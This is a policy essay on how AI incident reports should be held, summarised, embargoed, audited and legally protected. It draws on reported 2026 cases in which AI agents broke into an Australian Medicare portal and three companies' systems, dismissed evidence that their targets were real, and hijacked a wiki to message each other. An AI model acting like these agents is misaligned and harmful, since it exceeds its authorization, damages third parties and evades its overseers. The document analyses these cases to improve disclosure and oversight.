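Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 organizations run the same payment agent, and each has a 0.1% chance per week of a failure like the hospital group's. Waiting eight weeks for the originator's consent would mean about 24 failures. If a public notice led half of the organizations to change their settings within a week, it would prevent about ten of those failures. But publication would be a mistake if it also helped thieves rob more than ten of the organizations that had not acted. The holding body could often avoid helping thieves by publishing the new setting without explaining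 the flaw, as the NSA did with its advice on cryptography.

Governments might report less to a body with this power, especially after the travel bans that followed South Africa's report of Omicron. The danger test is therefore narrow and would not cover the hospital group's name or the developer's methods.

### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending during a test got into the non-public part of an Australian website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives an unusually exact timeline, based on documents that a minister released to parliament in November.

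| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent got into the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
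| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator had learned of the breach |
| 23 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public |

OpenAI apologized on 29 September. It said it had wanted to give Australia a full account and needed time to investigate, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. It added, "We should have shared preliminary findings sooner". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized again to a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026).

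The rule on warnings would have changed this case most. With a limit of 72 hours, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The warning would also have needed to go to a better address. A scheme could list contacts who are on duty day and night, and the coordinator's copy of the warning would have brought in the national cybersecurity staff at once. Because of a delay within Australia, they learned of the breach nine days after the email.

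A summary due 30 days after discovery would have appeared by 11 September, nearly two weeks before Albanese spoke. A fixed date would also have helped the government, because the documents show its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

OpenAI found the breach after 54 days. No release rule would have shortened that time, but better monitoring might have. OpenAI says its current systems would have alerted staff to the activity.

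OpenAI's apology of 29 September also covered three other Australian bodies whose websites its agents had reached. The company had told one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, only on 24 September, because it thought the access fell below its threshold for disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) points out that the apology did not include the threshold. A developer is poorly placed to judge how serious an intrusion is for another organization. The duty to warn should apply whenever an agent takes or attempts an unauthorized action on another organization's system, so that the organization can decide how much it matters.

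Before the October hearing, OpenAI disclosed another case involving the national parks and wildlife service of New South Wales. Kwon then promised that OpenAI would notify any further affected parties "promptly and directly", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Notifying parties directly deals with the public inbox, but the promise set no deadline, so OpenAI could have described a month as prompt for an investigation that covered billions of runs. The White House's AI task force also gave no specific deadline when it said in October that developers must disclose incidents "immediately".

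### Gemini and the three companies

In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a security test run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Gemini was supposed to attack a fictional company, but the test was mistakenly connected to the internet and the fictional company shared its name with a real one. The model guessed passwords until one worked. In the other two cases it used login details it found in public code repositories. It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

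Irregular notified the AI companies concerned in late July. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal uncovered them. Google said it had contacted the affected companies but did not say when. It had not named the companies or the version of Gemini involved by 20 September, when TechSpot published *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

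If Google contacted the companies soon after Irregular's notice, the rule on warnings would have changed nothing. The rule on summaries would have brought the public account forward by about three weeks, to late August. That summary could have left out the companies' names. The most useful fact in it would have been that an agent got into two companies with login details anyone could find online, because every company can search its own public code for the same mistake.

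A digest would also have helped in this case. Irregular confirmed that the security problems behind the Gemini intrusions had also led to incidents with other developers' models. The public learned of these incidents one company at a time over the summer. A holding body with all the reports could have explained in August that several of the incidents came from tests with the same unintended internet access, and other evaluators could have checked their own tests. Irregular says it had repaired its known problems weeks before Google's confirmation, so by then a digest would mainly have helped hold Google to account.

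In this case, Irregular ran the test and Google built the model. If the deadline started only when Google learned of the intrusions, a slow contractor could delay every disclosure. It would be safer to start it when the developer, its customer or its contractor first finds out, and to let the companies settle in their contracts who must tell whom.

### Early summaries that turn out to be wrong

OpenAI's reason for waiting should be taken seriously, because early accounts of AI incidents do contain mistakes. On 30 July Anthropic described three cases in which its Claude models had got into real systems during security tests. It called them closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It later concluded that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, which it considered a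 more serious fault in the model. It also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. Anthropic says its "desire to disclose incidents in a timely manner" had limited the first analysis.

OpenAI's first email to Australia also contained a mistake, even though OpenAI had worked for a month before sending it. The email said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's public account of 29 September stated that the model had retrieved some. An agency that believed the email might have put off changing its passwords.

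Anthropic correctly reported the three intrusions but was wrong about why they happened and how many there were. OpenAI correctly reported that its model had run commands on the server, but its reassurance was wrong. A first notice can therefore be issued early with fairly little risk of error if it reports only the system's recorded actions and leaves causes and motives for later. If it includes a reassurance, it should also say how much has been searched, for example "no copied passwords in the 40% of logs checked so far".

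Plain descriptions also help. It is still disputed whether OpenAI's agent "hacked" the Medicare portal, because the site may have given guests more access than its owners realized. A notice saying that the agent ran commands through the public page without a password would be accurate either way.

Each notice should have a version number and a label, such as "preliminary", "confirmed" or "corrected". Old versions should stay online with the changes marked, and everyone who received the first version should receive the correction. Some people will still remember only the first version, but that probably does less harm than a month in which nobody at Services Australia knew there was anything to repair.

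### The device reports missing from a public database

A public record can also mislead even when every entry in it is correct. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. Doctors and researchers search it to find out how often a device goes wrong.

From the late 1990s, the FDA's "alternative summary reporting" programme let some manufacturers send periodic summaries instead of individual reports for problems the FDA considered well understood. This reduced paperwork for manufacturers and the agency. The FDA kept the summaries in a separate internal database.

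In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, a health news service, revealed that at least 1.1 million medical device incidents, including some involving surgical staplers, had gone into an internal database since 2016. For 2016, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving staplers from the largest maker, while the internal one had nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public figures would have seen less than 1% of the total.

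The FDA ended the programme that year and in June released the old data, which covered about 5.7 million incidents since 1999. In March it had counted about 41,000 stapler reports since 2011. By May, with the summaries included, the count was nearly 110,000. In 2021 the FDA placed staplers for internal surgery under stricter controls. Manufacturers can still report some malfunctions in summary form, but those summaries now go into the public database.

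The programme began as an administrative convenience, and the people running an AI scheme would be tempted to set up something similar. A developer whose agents fall for the same trick 500 times a month will ask to send one spreadsheet instead of 500 reports. The request is sensible, but the public count should still rise by 500. The holding body should also list the kinds of reports that its public database leaves out, and put the list next to the search box so that a hospital comparing two agents would see it.

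The comparison with medicine is weaker on scale, because a new AI body would not have millions of reports to hide, and a missing category would be easier to notice. But the developer with the most incidents would gain the most from an exemption, so even a few exemptions could distort the record.

### Embargoes and automatic opening

A public summary leaves most of a report closed, and much of it could stay closed permanently unless an embargo sets a date for its release. The US government automatically declassifies most records of historical value after 25 years unless officials obtain an exemption. AI incident reports should open much sooner, because most of the models involved will be out of use within a few years.

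| Material | When it opens | Who can extend the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw in the payment software | 30 days after the repair, or after one year if there is no repair | The release officer, for six months at a time |
| The rest of the member-only report, without names of people or organizations | After three years | The head of the holding body, once, for two years |
| The agent's logs | After ten years, without personal data or working attack methods | An outside panel |
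| Patients' and employees' details | Never | No extension needed |

As with review dates, opening a report to the public should not depend on anyone's approval, because a busy office would fall behind. The originator should receive a reminder two months before the report opens and can then ask for an extension, with reasons.

Opening records automatically carries some risk. An old attack may still work against a clinic that never updated its software, and readers may easily guess a developer's name from a full public account. Staff would need to check each item for these risks before its opening date, which could take longer than writing summaries. A small body might begin with the three-year reports and keep logs closed until it has enough people to check them.

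### Independent audit and appeals

The FDA's internal database lasted for about two decades partly because few outsiders knew to ask about it. An auditor who can read everything would be more likely to notice such a gap in disclosure. The auditor should not work for the holding body or any originator, and should publish the findings without needing approval from either.

Each year the auditor could draw 30 closed reports at random and check whether any should have had a public summary. If staff had wrongly withheld summaries for 10% of closed reports, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them, but at 2% the chance would be only about 45%. The audit would therefore probably detect frequent withholding but could easily miss a single cover-up. The auditor should also compare some published summaries with the full reports, because a summary can be accurate and still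 omit an important fact, such as a warning that was ignored.

People who appeal have a particular incident in mind, so their appeals can identify individual cases, but nobody can appeal against the secrecy of a report they have never heard of. The holding body could therefore keep a public register that lists each report's number, the quarter it arrived, its broad category and the date it is due for release.

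A victim and a journalist would need different things from an appeal. A patient whose records an agent exposed needs to know which records were exposed, when, and who has them now, and could receive those facts privately even if the report stayed closed. A journalist wants publication, so the panel would have to weigh the public's interest against the five harms. It could order publication of a paraphrase if the original wording was dangerous.

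Existing appeal systems suggest that reviewers should come from outside the office that made the decision. In the United States, a panel drawn from several agencies hears appeals against refusals to declassify records, and it has released most of the documents it has reviewed, at least in part. The first refusal was evidently often too broad, but people do not appeal at random, so this does not mean that most secrets are unjustified.

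The World Bank is a closer parallel because it is an international organization. Since 2010, people refused a document have been able to appeal to a board of outside experts on the grounds that the bank broke its own disclosure rules. If they argue instead that the public interest outweighs a valid restriction, a committee of the bank's own staff makes the final decision. A body that holds AI incident reports should let its outside panel hear both kinds of appeal, because a journalist asking about a dangerous agent will usually be appealing on public interest grounds.

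## Protecting the tiers against courts, regulators and leaks

A holding body can promise the hospital group that only member governments will read its report, but the promise does not bind a judge. Suppose the same payment agent empties a clinic's bank account six months after the near miss, and the clinic sues the developer. The clinic's lawyers would want the hospital group's report because it could help show that the developer already knew about the problem. A court could order the group to hand over its copy, and the group could not refuse by citing an international secretariat's rules.

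Freedom-of-information offices and stock-market regulators also follow national law. Only a change in that law, or a treaty that national courts apply, can stop them from making a report public.

| How a report could get out | Possible protection | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders the holding body to produce it | Immunity for the body's archives | Copies that companies and governments hold |
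| A journalist requests it from a member government | An exemption in that country's public-records law | Copies in countries without an exemption |
| A victim or prosecutor gets it from the company | A limit on its use in court | The facts behind the report |
| One agency passes it to another | A rule on who may receive it and for what purpose | Anything the second agency can demand from the company itself |
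| A listed company has to inform investors | A short delay on security grounds | Most other news that would affect the share price |
| An employee or official leaks it | Penalties, and a lawful channel for whistleblowers | Anything already published |

### Immunity for the holding body's archives

A 1946 convention makes the archives of the United Nations and all documents it holds "inviolable", so courts cannot order the UN to produce them and police cannot search for them. Similar agreements cover the IAEA and the OECD. A 1945 US law gives the same protection to organizations that the president designates, but the president can withdraw the designation.

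A new body has this immunity only if governments grant it. A voluntary pilot without a treaty, like the one Singapore proposed, would have none, and if a ministry stored the reports, its country's courts could order it to produce them. Storing the reports in an existing organization would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty.

Archive immunity gives little protection to copies held elsewhere. After the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued, and Britain's highest court ruled that documents the council's staff had properly given to outsiders were no longer part of its protected archives. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that a leaked American diplomatic cable could be used as evidence because nothing showed it had come from the embassy's archive.

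A scheme with 20 members could produce 22 copies of the hospital group's report: the group's own, one for each national coordinator, and the holding body's. Archive immunity clearly covers only the holding body's copy. A treaty could declare that every copy belongs to the holding body, though a national court might not accept this for a document the hospital group wrote itself. Letting members read reports on the holding body's computers, without downloading them, would be more reliable because fewer copies would exist.

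### Freedom-of-information requests

Disclosure under freedom of information law is the risk with the best evidence, since Danish aviation reports fell after 1997 following disclosures under the country's freedom of information act. British law exempts confidential information that the government received from another state or an international organization, but officials must still release it unless the case for secrecy outweighs the case for disclosure. American law exempts classified information, confidential commercial information and anything that another federal statute specifically protects. A statute written for AI incident reports would be the most predictable of these exemptions, because an originator could read it before filing and would not have to guess how an official might later weigh the arguments.

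If 19 of 20 members exempt foreign reports from their disclosure laws, a journalist can still request them from the twentieth, so it makes sense to require the exemption as a condition of membership. The exemption should end when the embargo does, or national offices could keep refusing requests for a report that the holding body has already made public.

American agencies cannot use freedom-of-information exemptions to withhold documents from Congress. A legislator can also request information directly from the company, and public-records exemptions do not apply to such requests. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions.

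### What AI laws allowed by December 2026

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement arm for these models. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. Those authorities must then notify the Commission immediately, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. At least two public bodies therefore see an Article 73 report before the question of sharing it abroad arises.

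Under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act, authorities must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and open investigations. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Deletion helps security but makes it harder to keep incident reports for years. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published an argument that Article 78 shields companies too much, and that regulators should get access on confidential but enforceable terms.

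California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public-records act. Officials can share the reports with the federal government and other state bodies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when they do, according to Counsel Stack. Because the exemption is in state law, a copy sent to the federal government is protected from disclosure only if a federal exemption applies.

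New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that a new office in the state's financial regulator will write the detailed rules. The act exempts incident reports from public records requests, but its rules on sharing them are looser than California's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the New York office "may consider, at its discretion" the risks that California's officials must consider.

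The federal process for AI companies to report incidents is still being designed. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing it. The next day, as Hoefer describes, three agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, including channels for sharing reports of incidents and near misses with the agencies. The practices call for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and a report on what went wrong. Voluntary guidance cannot by itself exempt those documents from public records requests or keep them out of court.

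| Law | Protection from public requests | Who else may receive a report | Route to an international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Authorities must respect confidentiality | Other EU authorities, and foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | None named |
| California's SB 53 | Exempt | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | None named |
| New York's RAISE Act | Exempt | Similar to California | Probably none |
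| US federal process | General exemptions only | Not settled | Not settled |

None of these laws clearly lets an authority send a confidential report to an international body. The EU's law comes closest, because Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if an arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality. The arrangement can be multilateral, so a group of regulators could share reports with one another and use the holding body only for administration. But a national coordinator in a research institute or a foreign ministry might not count as a regulator.

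Companies could also send reports themselves, since Article 78 binds the authorities and others who apply the act, and the American exemptions govern what officials release. A common form would make this easier. In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it seeks to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's reporting framework wherever possible. If the forms matched, a company could write one report for both, but that would not give an authority permission to share the report.

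The hospital group's near miss would probably fall outside all the mandatory rules, because nobody suffered the kinds of harm they cover. California's exemption applies to reports of critical safety incidents filed under its law, so a voluntary report of a near miss might not qualify. Voluntary near-miss reports, which an international scheme needs most, could therefore have the least legal protection. Governments could solve this by extending the exemption to any report filed with the scheme, including voluntary ones.

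### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, and both OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents about their agents' break-ins. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews investigation. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

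It is disputed whether the act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question. Lawyers told reporters that an exemption for research places testing outside the act. Fischer and Presta add that the act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the Hugging Face attack, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

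OpenAI may therefore have filed a report it did not have to file, and then faced an investigation. Other companies could conclude that it is safer to say nothing. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and the AI Office could have asked OpenAI about it anyway. The inquiry is better evidence of the risk of reporting too little than of the risk of reporting at all.

The AI Office both receives reports and enforces the law, unlike NASA, which cannot punish pilots. It can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protection is much weaker than immunity, because investigators can still use a report to decide where to look.

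The Commission has also withheld at least one harmless fact, the date when OpenAI filed its report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not give its date. The date would not help an attacker or a competitor, and without it the public cannot judge whether OpenAI reported on time. A holding body should publish filing dates once an incident is public.

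For cases that may end in a fine, the EU has more detailed rules. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a company facing preliminary findings can have named outside lawyers and experts read the Commission's file, normally unredacted. They may use the documents only in that case or in related AI Act proceedings. This resembles a restricted technical annex with a use limit. Anyone who volunteers documents for such a case accepts this access. If the hospital group helped the Commission investigate the developer, the developer's outside lawyers could therefore read the group's papers.

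The same rules usefully limit secrecy by letting the Commission require a company to justify each confidentiality claim and describe each passage it removes. If the company does not, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets. The Commission can also publish confidential information when there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company at least a week's notice.

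### How European aviation law limits the use of reports

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, is the fullest model of a limit on how reports may be used. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers have 72 hours to report certain safety events, and their employers then have another 72 hours to inform the authority. Authorities keep personal details out of the national databases and share the reports through a central European one. Authorities and companies may use the information only to maintain or improve aviation safety, not to assign blame or liability.

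The regulation gives individuals three further protections:

- Governments must not start proceedings over an unplanned or accidental violation that they know about only because somebody reported it.
- If a disciplinary or administrative case starts for another reason, the authorities cannot use the report against the person who filed it or anyone it mentions.
- Employers must not punish staff on the basis of what they report.

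These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or what lawyers would usually call gross negligence. The regulation describes the latter as a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The failure must also have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. A mechanic keeps the protection after misreading a gauge but probably loses it after signing for an inspection that never took place.

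In an AI company, an engineer who left a password in a log file would be like the mechanic with the gauge. A manager who restarted a test after learning that agents had taken over a server would be a harder case. A body separate from the one that holds the reports should decide such cases, because people who report incidents would lose trust in the holding body if it also judged them.

The regulation does not override national criminal law, so a prosecutor can still bring charges. It calls for aviation and justice authorities to agree in advance on how to balance a prosecution against the need for future reports. It also protects workers more than companies, whereas a developer sending a report abroad would mainly want protection for itself.

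A strict use limit can also keep information out of the public tier. The Dutch broadcaster RTL asked its government for information about aviation incidents in eastern Ukraine from before flight MH17 was shot down there in 2014. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that neither the public nor the media had a right to such information in any form. An AI scheme that copied the regulation would need a separate duty to publish summaries.

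### Listed companies

A company listed on a stock exchange cannot promise to keep a failure secret if investors would consider it important. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the response.

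The US Attorney General can delay the disclosure by finding that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days and be extended by another 30, then by a further 60 in extraordinary national security cases. A holding body's embargo is not a valid reason for delay, so the originator would have to persuade the Attorney General that disclosure posed such a risk.

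The rule covers incidents that threaten the company's own systems or data. If an AI agent breaks into a listed company, the victim may have to disclose the break-in, but the agent's developer may not have to disclose anything under this rule. The developer still must not mislead investors, and it might have to disclose on other grounds a failure that could drive away major customers.

EU rules let a listed company delay disclosing information if it has a legitimate interest in doing so and can keep the information confidential. A leak from any member government would end that delay.

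Readers of member-only reports could also profit from them. An official who learned of an undisclosed flaw in a publicly traded developer's system could sell the company's shares before the price fell. A holding body should forbid readers to trade in companies whose reports they can open, and its record of who opened each report would help investigators catch anyone who broke that rule.

### California's lawsuit and the fear of creating evidence

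California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that he then ordered the company to supply information under a subpoena. The state sued in November, claiming that the attack was foreseeable. That claim depends on what staff knew beforehand, and OpenAI's own technical report had described the warnings they missed.

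Hoefer points out that a candid report can be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to an engineer, because it lays out what failed and what the company knew at the time. Lawyers for another developer might therefore advise it to write a shorter report. The lawsuit is weak evidence against confidential reporting, though, because OpenAI had published its account and the state could also demand information by subpoena. The case also did not test how well SB 53 protects a mandatory report, since none was due.

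SB 53 would have given OpenAI limited protection anyway, because exempting a report from public-records requests does not stop the state from using it in its own case. The law also allows the attorney general, among other officials, to pass reports on. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions.

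The case against such protection is serious. If the clinic could use neither the hospital group's report nor the developer's internal records, it might have no way to prove that the developer knew about the danger. The developer would have benefited from the warning without being held responsible for ignoring it. A civil lawsuit may be the clinic's only remedy, because criminal law may not help. Fischer and Presta note that the main American law on computer crime requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself.

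The usual compromise protects the report but not the facts behind it. A 2022 American law on cyber attacks against critical infrastructure keeps a company's report to the government out of evidence, along with anything the company created solely to prepare it. Records that exist for any other reason get no protection. Under a similar rule for AI, the clinic's position would look like this:

| Material | Could the clinic use it in court? |
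|---|---|
| The hospital group's report to the holding body | No |
| Drafts and letters written only to prepare the report | No |
| The agent's logs | Yes |
| Emails between the developer's engineers about the failure | Yes |
| Testimony from the clerk who cancelled the payments | Yes |

The clinic would have to do more work, but it could still prove its case if the records survived. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires some AI logs to be kept for at least six months, but the clinic lost its money six months after the near miss, so some records might already be gone. Filing a report should therefore oblige both the originator and the developer to preserve the logs and related messages for several years.

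Companies may also try to protect all their analysis by putting it in the report. In 2017, Florida's supreme court ruled that a federal law protecting voluntary safety reports did not cover hospital incident records that state law already required. An AI scheme should likewise protect only documents that a company creates for the scheme. If SB 53 or the AI Act already requires a document, sending a copy to the holding body should not make it harder for a court to obtain.

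Each country's rule binds only its own courts. If Portugal had no such rule, a Portuguese clinic could ask a Portuguese court for the report even though an American court would refuse. Members would need to adopt the same limit, preferably in the treaty that creates the holding body.

### Whistleblowers

Legal protection for reports does not help if a company never writes one. Employees may be the only other people who know about the incident, so they need protection too. SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who report certain risks or violations, according to the California State Assembly. Their reports are also exempt from public-records requests. But the law covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it probably would not protect an engineer who wrote to an international body.

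New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the final RAISE Act, as MultiState reports in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Europe, the AI Office has opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law to the authorities, and those who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

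The holding body's staff and national officials need a similar rule. Suppose an official reads in a member-only report that thousands of organizations run the faulty payment agent and that nobody has warned them. The official should be able to take this to the independent auditor, who can already read everything. If the auditor does nothing and the danger continues, the official should be able to tell the public, without being punished, which setting to change. The same protection should not cover publishing the attack steps or the hospital group's name, which the public doesn't need.

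### Penalties for leaks

International officials usually have immunity for what they do in their jobs, so a national court may be unable to punish one who leaks a report. The chemical weapons treaty therefore lets the head of the OPCW discipline staff and, for serious breaches, waive their immunity. It also provides a special commission for confidentiality disputes between the organization and a member state. But it does not make the organization liable for leaks by its staff, so a company whose trade secrets were leaked might have nobody to sue. An AI holding body should offer such companies independent arbitration and carry insurance to pay any award.

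National courts have jurisdiction over national coordinators, companies and researchers, so each member could make deliberate leaking an offence, as Denmark did for its aviation reports. Anyone who reports an accidental leak within a day could be exempt from punishment, for the same reason that pilots who report incidents are protected. Otherwise, an official who expects to be fired for sending a report to the wrong address may hide the mistake, and the originator would not know to change its passwords.

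A member government that leaks on purpose is harder to punish, because no court can fine it. The other members can stop sending it member-only reports, but that government may then stop reporting its own incidents. The threat therefore works best against a country that gets more useful information from the others than it gives them.
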